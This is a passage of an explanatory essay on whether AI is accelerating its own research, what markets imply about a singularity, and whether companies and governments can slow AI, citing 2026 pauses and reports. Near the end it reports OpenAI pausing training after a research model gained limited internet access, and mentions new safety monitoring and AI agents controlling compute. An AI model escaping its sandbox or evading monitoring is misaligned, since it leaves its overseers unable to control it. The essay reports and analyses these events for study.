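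The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended 2000 at about 1,320. It fell below 800 in 2002 and did not reach three times its 2000 close until 2021. In early December 2026 it was at about 7,290, or 5.5 times that close. Consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period, so the real gain averaged about 4 percent a year.

Kurzweil's argument leaves out the interest rate. Faster growth means higher future profits, but by the saving rule it also raises the interest rate, which makes those profits worth less today. If a share will pay $1 next year and its payments then grow at the same rate as the economy forever, its price is $1/(r − g), where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate. The table assumes an impatience rate of 3 percent a year and ignores the extra return investors want for taking risks.

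| θ | Share price with 2% growth | Share price with 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 |
| 1 | $33 | $33 |
| 2 | $20 | $14 |

When θ is 0.5, which is close to what Chow and colleagues found in bond data, Kurzweil is right about the direction, and growth of about 4.7 percent would be enough to triple the price. But they also cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a θ of about 10, in which case faster growth would make share prices fall sharply. (One sentence in their 2023 draft states this condition backwards, but the example that follows is correct.)

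Kurzweil also complained that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was keeping interest rates high to fight inflation that did not exist. But the saving rule suggests that long-term real rates would have risen even without inflation if investors had accepted his growth forecast.

Share prices are a poor guide to a singularity for other reasons too. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of a singularity lowers their prices while hope for one raises them. Shareholders might also miss the gains if competition passes them to customers, a government takes over the leading company, or that company isn't listed on a stock market. Some people might buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much around model releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the AI companies.

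### A boom without a singularity

In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating it. Investors could be wrong, since even professional forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Anyone certain of a coming singularity could try to profit by borrowing for 30 years at a real rate of about 3 percent. But the bet might take decades to pay off and would be worthless if the singularity killed everyone, so a few confident traders might be unable to correct the rate.

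Corporate investment suggests more optimism than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They calculate that a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify that spending. That is a very large increase, but it need not lead to endless acceleration. The managers who decide on the spending may also be more optimistic than buyers of government bonds.

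Halperin thinks the AI boom could turn out like the late 1990s, with rapid growth and large profits for AI companies but no singularity. Investors do not need to expect more than that to fund the boom. Someone who lends to Alphabet for ten years only needs the company to stay solvent, and search advertising might be enough for that even if AI disappoints.

A widespread belief in a singularity could make the boom harder to finance by raising real interest rates. At a real rate of 3 percent, $100 million of chips that last five years must earn about $22 million a year to repay their cost, compared with $34 million at 21 percent. For a $100 million power station that lasts 30 years, the amount rises from $5 million to $21 million a year. AI companies might earn enough to pay such rates if growth took off, but they would have to pay them as soon as investors expected it to.

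## Is AI speeding up its own research?

If AI begins to drive its own progress, its developers should notice long before bond traders do. Developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest training methods, so a better model may help them produce its successor sooner. I. J. Good described this technological loop in 1965.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues proposed a way to check for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Unlike Good, they do not think full automation guarantees an explosion, because research could still slow if new ideas became hard enough to find.

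### Three numbers to multiply

The test follows one trip around the loop and multiplies three elasticities.

1. The return to research: how much algorithmic efficiency eventually improves when research effort grows by 1 percent.
2. The effect of capability on research: how much research effort effectively grows when models become more capable. Effort includes staff, experiments and the models' own work.
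3. The effect of efficiency on capability: how much more capable models become when developers use their compute more efficiently.

Applied to AI software alone, the explosion condition is that the product is above 1. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of more than 1 percent, and progress accelerates. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless developers add staff or chips.

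Cunningham and colleagues set the first number, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one more point takes about 17 percent better efficiency if compute is fixed. With a return of 1, that improvement also makes it about 17 percent harder to keep up the pace, so the extra point must make research that much more productive. Cunningham and colleagues give this threshold as 15 percent because they measure the change in logarithms. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive on that logarithmic measure.

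There is hardly any evidence on the second number, so they made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points below Opus 4.8, came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, well short of 1.

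Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and the top of that range, a doubling over 16 points, would be about 4 percent a point. Staff are also only one part of research. If experiments matter as much as staff do, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort, which again gives about 4 percent a point.

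But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. One sign of such a rise is an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In it, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, while the April 2026 model did so 64 percent of the time.

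### How firm is the threshold?

The first number depends on two growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well. The table shows how the threshold changes with them.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Growth in research effort a year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |
| 10× | 5× | 11% |

In the second row, the 9 percent estimate would already be enough. Epoch AI's latest estimate of efficiency growth is in fact tenfold a year, with a wide margin of error. But research effort may be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The method also assumes that efficiency has been improving at a steady rate, so it is less reliable if acceleration has already begun.

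The third number may be too high, because many of the best methods work well only in large training runs. If better methods improved capability half as much when compute was fixed, the threshold would double to about 31 percent.

AI might also help with only part of the research. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 55 percent of the original compute, and it would still need 50 percent even if that stage used none. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could look like runaway progress until the other stage becomes the bottleneck.

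In an experiment at METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements by people cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly.

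### Adding customers' money

The 15 percent threshold leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that includes this loop but do not put numbers into it.

If compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, each additional point of capability would have to increase the compute budget by roughly 4 percent to raise the total from 0.6 to 1. Over 16 points, the budget would nearly double. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so higher spending could plausibly make up the shortfall that remains after software improvements.

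However, not all of that spending results from better models. Much of the industry's money comes from investors betting on future earnings. A developer can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, which does not increase the total money available to the industry.

The combined revenue of AI companies can also seem to accelerate when no company is growing any faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first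 year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth slowed to an annual rate of less than fivefold.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

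The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

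Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring of 2026 with no lasting change of pace. That explanation is much less plausible once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

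METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. This is the claim that matters most for a feedback loop, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own.

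Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed in tone. In its public risk report in August, the company described the effect of AI on its research as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

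Anthropic's safety policy defines that threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

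A doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply that AI is speeding up researchers' work far more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, divides progress into better methods and more compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers and experiments, researchers then have to work nine times as fast. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, and raises the estimate to about ten because diminishing returns have been building up for months. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

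Cotra's last step also shows why doubling the pace of progress does not necessarily lead to runaway acceleration. If AI kept making researchers ten times as fast but no faster, diminishing returns would gradually slow progress towards its old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the research but people remained involved.

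On 30 November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that Google DeepMind now attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. AI agents already control some of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

The two statements could both be true, since AI could do more and more of the work while the overall pace stayed the same. The October report is better evidence on the pace because it assesses it directly, while the November remark is about what produced the gains. Both companies may also be right, and Anthropic may have got more out of AI in its research. But no outside group has published a study of Google DeepMind like METR's, so the two findings are hard to compare.

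### More code, but how much more research?

Code is easier to count than research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that this might mean 2.8 times as much research output. The calculation assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that the other half has not sped up. Under those assumptions, total output in a standard economic model rises with the square root of the amount of code.

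Some of the extra code may have little value. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people now ask for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. If AI code were 1.83 times as long as human code, a version of the model that separates routine from important code would put the gain for researchers at a factor of about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5. Because research also needs compute, that gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than 2.

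The figure of 1.83 is uncertain because it comes from only ten developers in a METR trial and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. But Kwa doubts that longer programs explain most of the growth at Anthropic. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, although the newer models were not much wordier. Researchers may also be writing more code because it has become more enjoyable, which would raise the count without producing more research.

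People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment. These problems are one reason METR (2026) gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report.

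### Fast progress on tasks that are easy to check

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, but many jobs don't consist of such tasks. A computer can check in seconds whether a new program runs faster than the old one, so a developer can train an AI on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Finding out whether a new way of teaching fractions works may take a school year, and teachers may still disagree about the result.

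Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise the output of the whole economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If these capabilities are strong enough, the product of the three numbers can exceed 1 even if AI gets no better at running a school or a hospital. Progress could then be extremely fast in software, mathematics and parts of chemistry, and slow in most other work.

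The benchmarks that show AI progress accelerating mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI has had little effect on ordinary businesses so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

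Narrow progress could spread if, for example, an AI that is very good at improving algorithms found a way for models to learn from a handful of examples, as people do. Models would then be useful in jobs that produce little data. But until something like that happens, a narrow acceleration would add little to the income of most industries. Software companies would pay for better coding models, but AI developers spend so much on data centres that much of the revenue they need to cover it would have to come from other kinds of work. A developer could therefore be improving its algorithms faster every month and still need investors to pay for its next data centre.

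## Can a profitable technology be refused?

AI companies and their investors repeatedly decide whether to pay for the next data centre, so in principle they could stop. Vernor Vinge thought competition would keep anyone from holding back for long. Other writers have since turned that idea into a general theory of technology, and in 2026 AI companies and the US government tested part of it.

People who argue about stopping a technology often mean different things: delaying it, steering it, or refusing it. Steering changes which version people build or what they use it for. Refusing means leaving it unbuilt for as long as anyone could profit from it. The claim of economic momentum rules out refusal but leaves room for a good deal of delay and steering.

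### The case that nobody can stop it

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Marx's remark is about technology's effect on society, but a stronger version of determinism holds that nobody can change which technologies arrive.

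The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, defend the stronger version. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. It argues that physical constraints determine which inventions depend on which, and that economic incentives ensure somebody takes each step as soon as it becomes possible.

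Part of their evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits the pattern, because they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

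These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would still have invented the telephone. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone in 1876, so the example cannot show what happens when everyone who could invent something agrees not to. A list of inventions also leaves out technologies that were never invented, including any that people refused to develop.

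Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Historians often explain this by saying the Aztecs had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed them, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull wheeled vehicles.

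Such old examples may not tell us much about modern companies. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism makes the path of technology more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. The essay *No True Scotland* objects that nobody has found a good rule for deciding which past societies count, and that people tend to dismiss the ones that do not fit their theory. If Heilbroner is right, the Aztecs' lack of carts is weak evidence against economic momentum, and their street grids are equally weak evidence for it.

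The third part of the argument is a list of failed bans. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within about five years as the software spread online. These three cases do not show how often such efforts fail. China, for example, kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune.

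Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them. Many governments have still limited themselves. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But the countries that rely most on these weapons have kept them.

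Human cloning is harder for Mechanize's founders to explain. They say cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They therefore end with a narrower claim than they began with, that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use.

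### Competition as a filter

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation survive, which could make technology look predetermined even if nobody wants it to advance. Suppose one of ten rival kingdoms adopts a better gun. The others have to copy it or risk conquest, so after a few generations every surviving kingdom has the gun, whatever its rulers preferred. Dafoe thinks explanations based on determinism and on human choice can both be right at different scales. A ruler may have real choices over a decade that make little difference to the region over several centuries.

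This filter works only if someone adopts the technology first. If all ten kingdoms do without the gun, none loses a war for lack of it. Dafoe's mechanism explains why refusing a technology alone is dangerous, but it does not rule out refusing it together.

Ray Kurzweil's reply to Bill Joy, who wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, rests on the same kind of competition. Kurzweil thought it was impossible to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because too many separate projects were contributing to it. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. But he supported "fine grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

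A company that follows this guideline gives up one dangerous feature but can still sell nanotechnology and keep most of the profit, which may be why Kurzweil thought the guideline would work. He accepted steering a technology but not refusing it, so he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much people could give up before losing to competitors.

### A race between two companies

A simple game shows when competition would have this effect. Suppose two AI companies, Alpha and Beta, compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit. Each can race or hold back. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing also raises the risk of a serious accident, so each company's expected losses rise by $20 billion for every company that races.

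| | Beta holds back | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha holds back | Alpha $50bn, Beta $50bn | Alpha $0, Beta $60bn |
| Alpha races | Alpha $60bn, Beta $0 | Alpha $10bn, Beta $10bn |

If Beta holds back, Alpha earns $60 billion by racing and $50 billion by holding back. If Beta races, Alpha earns $10 billion by racing and nothing by holding back. Alpha therefore earns more by racing, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. Both race and earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

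Each company races because racing gains it $30 billion of the market and costs it $20 billion in expected accidents. If the expected cost rose above $30 billion, both companies would hold back without any agreement. A fine of more than $10 billion for racing would have the same effect. The harm to everyone else does not affect either company's choice, which is the usual argument for government involvement.

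Real companies also make the choice repeatedly. If Alpha and Beta play this game every year, each can offer to hold back for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the deal gains $10 billion that year and loses $40 billion in every later year. The deal is likely to fail if cheating is easy to hide or if a one-year lead would decide the contest permanently. Otherwise it is likely to hold. People who expect AI to accelerate its own research have a reason to think a one-year lead could be decisive, which makes their predictions of a race more plausible.

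### What the critics dispute

Drago calls Mechanize's position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He argues that nobody could prove the position wrong. Its supporters can say that a technology offered a decisive advantage if people develop it, and that it did not if people give it up. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle cloning. To test their rule, someone would have to estimate a technology's advantages before knowing whether people adopted it.

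His main example of steering is renewable energy. Governments paid for solar and wind power for decades while fossil fuels were cheaper, and manufacturers learned to cut costs as they built more, so both can now compete on price. This suggests that public money can change which technology succeeds, much as fuel taxes led to more clean car patents. But the shift took decades, and people still burn a great deal of coal, so it is weak evidence that anyone can refuse a technology quickly.

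Drago wants developers to steer AI in a similar way, towards tools that assist workers. He thinks these tools could improve quickly because they have so many potential customers, but that companies must build them before automation leaves those customers without an income. Barnett and colleagues answer that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Neither side has much evidence for its forecast.

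Drago also notes that the best AI researchers are scarce, so their choices matter. He says one of them turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. He accuses Mechanize of calling its goal inevitable in order to recruit such people, since nobody needs to work for something that will happen anyway. This accusation is weaker, because Mechanize's founders say they want to bring full automation sooner, and someone can consistently try to hurry an event they believe is inevitable. Both sides also have a commercial interest, as Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to represent individual users.

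The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Mechanize overlooks the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. It is poorly coordinated today, but new institutions and tools might let it choose among technologies deliberately. He expects a race between people who build such tools and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. In the two-company game, better coordination would let Alpha and Beta check on each other and enforce a deal. Kulveit's point shows that past failures need not continue, but not that coordination will improve in time.

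Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable can still see value in delaying it. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts that technology largely shapes society, but argues that the route to a fixed destination still matters. Britain was probably always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also recognizes that delay can do harm. If self-driving cars would prevent fatal accidents, more people die each year that the cars are delayed.

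### Valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people held back despite a strong incentive to pursue them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for three cases. One is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet directly, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Another is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works.

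| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, which led to bans and costly rules |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics committees were slow to accept the risk to volunteers |

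These estimates differ by up to a factor of ten, and the one for nuclear power may be too low. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that some countries' restrictions have cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Despite this uncertainty, the amounts are large enough to count against the idea that people always adopt valuable technologies.

Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, new rules and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. High costs then gave customers another reason to choose other sources of power. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown that it is safe, but they also oppose the experiments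 that might show it.

Small groups can have a large influence early on. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke with this in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because an ethics committee will be blamed for approving a fatal trial but will rarely hear from the people it might have saved by not delaying a good vaccine.

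The main weakness of these cases is that a technology can be valuable to society without being profitable to anyone. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Nobody could charge the whole world for a cooler climate. Pfizer and Moderna would have gained little from selling their vaccines a month or two earlier, since the demand would still have been there later. Nuclear power is a better test, but many of its benefits, such as cleaner air and fewer deaths, do not appear in a utility's accounts. So two of the three cases barely test economic momentum, which is a claim about profit.

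Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, provide a better test because companies were already selling them at a profit. AI Impacts lists them as a possible case but has not investigated them. After scientists found that the gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and production has almost ended worldwide. A profitable technology can therefore be given up. But chemical companies could sell replacements, and refrigerators kept working, so customers lost very little.

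### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

Mechanize's rule suggests comparing technologies by whether they have substitutes and how soon they become profitable. The game is a reason to compare the number of competitors too, and AI Impacts' doubts are a reason to ask who collects the gains.

| Technology | Substitutes | Time until it pays | Who could develop it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
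| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, dams | Years | Companies with large, visible sites | Owners and the public |
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions | Mostly decades | Perhaps one large country | The public |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Months | A few drug companies | Mostly the public |
| Human cloning | Ordinary reproduction | Decades | Many laboratories | Unclear |
| Advanced AI | Workers, older AI models | Months | A few companies, with others following | Developers and customers |

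In most columns, AI looks harder to refuse than the other technologies. It earns money within months, and much of it goes to the company that developed the AI. But if the choice is about the next model rather than AI as a whole, the substitutes are better than Mechanize suggests, because customers can use the previous model, which may be nearly as good. A company or country therefore loses little by skipping one model, but loses more with each further model it skips.

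The small number of leading developers makes restraint easier. AI Impacts argues that the experience with nuclear power is more relevant if powerful AI requires large, easily tracked facilities. The most advanced models currently need such facilities. But an inspector could struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Nuclear safety rules can also be useful despite some failures, because the danger rises roughly with the number of plants, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

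The number of possible developers also grows as costs fall. Cheaper chips and better methods have recently cut the cost of matching a given model about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years. An agreement among four companies might then have to include hundreds. Those four could still slow this process by doing less research or keeping their methods secret, since much of the saving comes from the leaders' discoveries.

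Governments could also slow AI by limiting sales, because the leading developers need revenue and investors' confidence to pay for chips and would have less to spend on research. Nuclear engineers stopped learning when companies stopped building plants, and something similar could happen in AI. But researchers can improve a model that nobody outside the company uses, so a ban on sales alone might not stop a well-funded developer.

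### The pauses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company with a seven-month lead can wait two months without falling behind, so holding back was easier for Anthropic than it would have been in a race between equals.

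In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold indefinitely. The reasons were a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

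In the two-company game, holding back while a rival races is the worst choice. OpenAI may have held back anyway because the danger to the company itself had grown, which changes the numbers in the table, or because it loses little from a short pause. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so even if all of it were monitored, about seven weeks of growth would make up for the extra use.

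The pause may also have had a commercial benefit. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Chips that are not training a new model can serve customers, if the company can switch them from one task to the other. Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

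*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any of them could already have slowed down alone. The laboratories' proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation, because the laboratories were competing with each other and with China. OpenAI did make one substantial sacrifice by delaying its stock-market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety.

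OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI skipped version 6.1.

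OpenAI therefore seems to have refused one version of a product and delayed the product by a few weeks. It also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any such training run. These are real examples of steering, but no leading company proposed giving up more advanced AI, so the events of 2026 don't test whether a joint refusal would have failed.

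The timing fits what AI Impacts found about "warning shots", the accidents and scandals that opponents of a technology cite for decades. OpenAI slowed down after its security failures, and the September statements followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning. A worse accident might produce much stronger restraint, as the Chernobyl disaster did in nuclear power.

### Can governments make a slowdown last?

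The US government showed in June that it can take a commercial AI model off the market within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

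A government order binds every company in the country at once, but not companies elsewhere, and the White House has been reluctant to slow American developers for fear of losing the lead over China. The June withdrawal shows that a government can interrupt a profitable technology. However, it lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the following quarter, so it does not show that a government would accept the losses from an interruption lasting years.

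Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. In September, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had illegally coordinated to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To customers, a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks much like a cartel agreement. In the game, the law would punish Alpha and Beta for making the deal that leaves them both better off.

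Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose other ways to organise such talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slower race would also save the companies some money. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting the same limits for every company, so that rivals would not have to negotiate.

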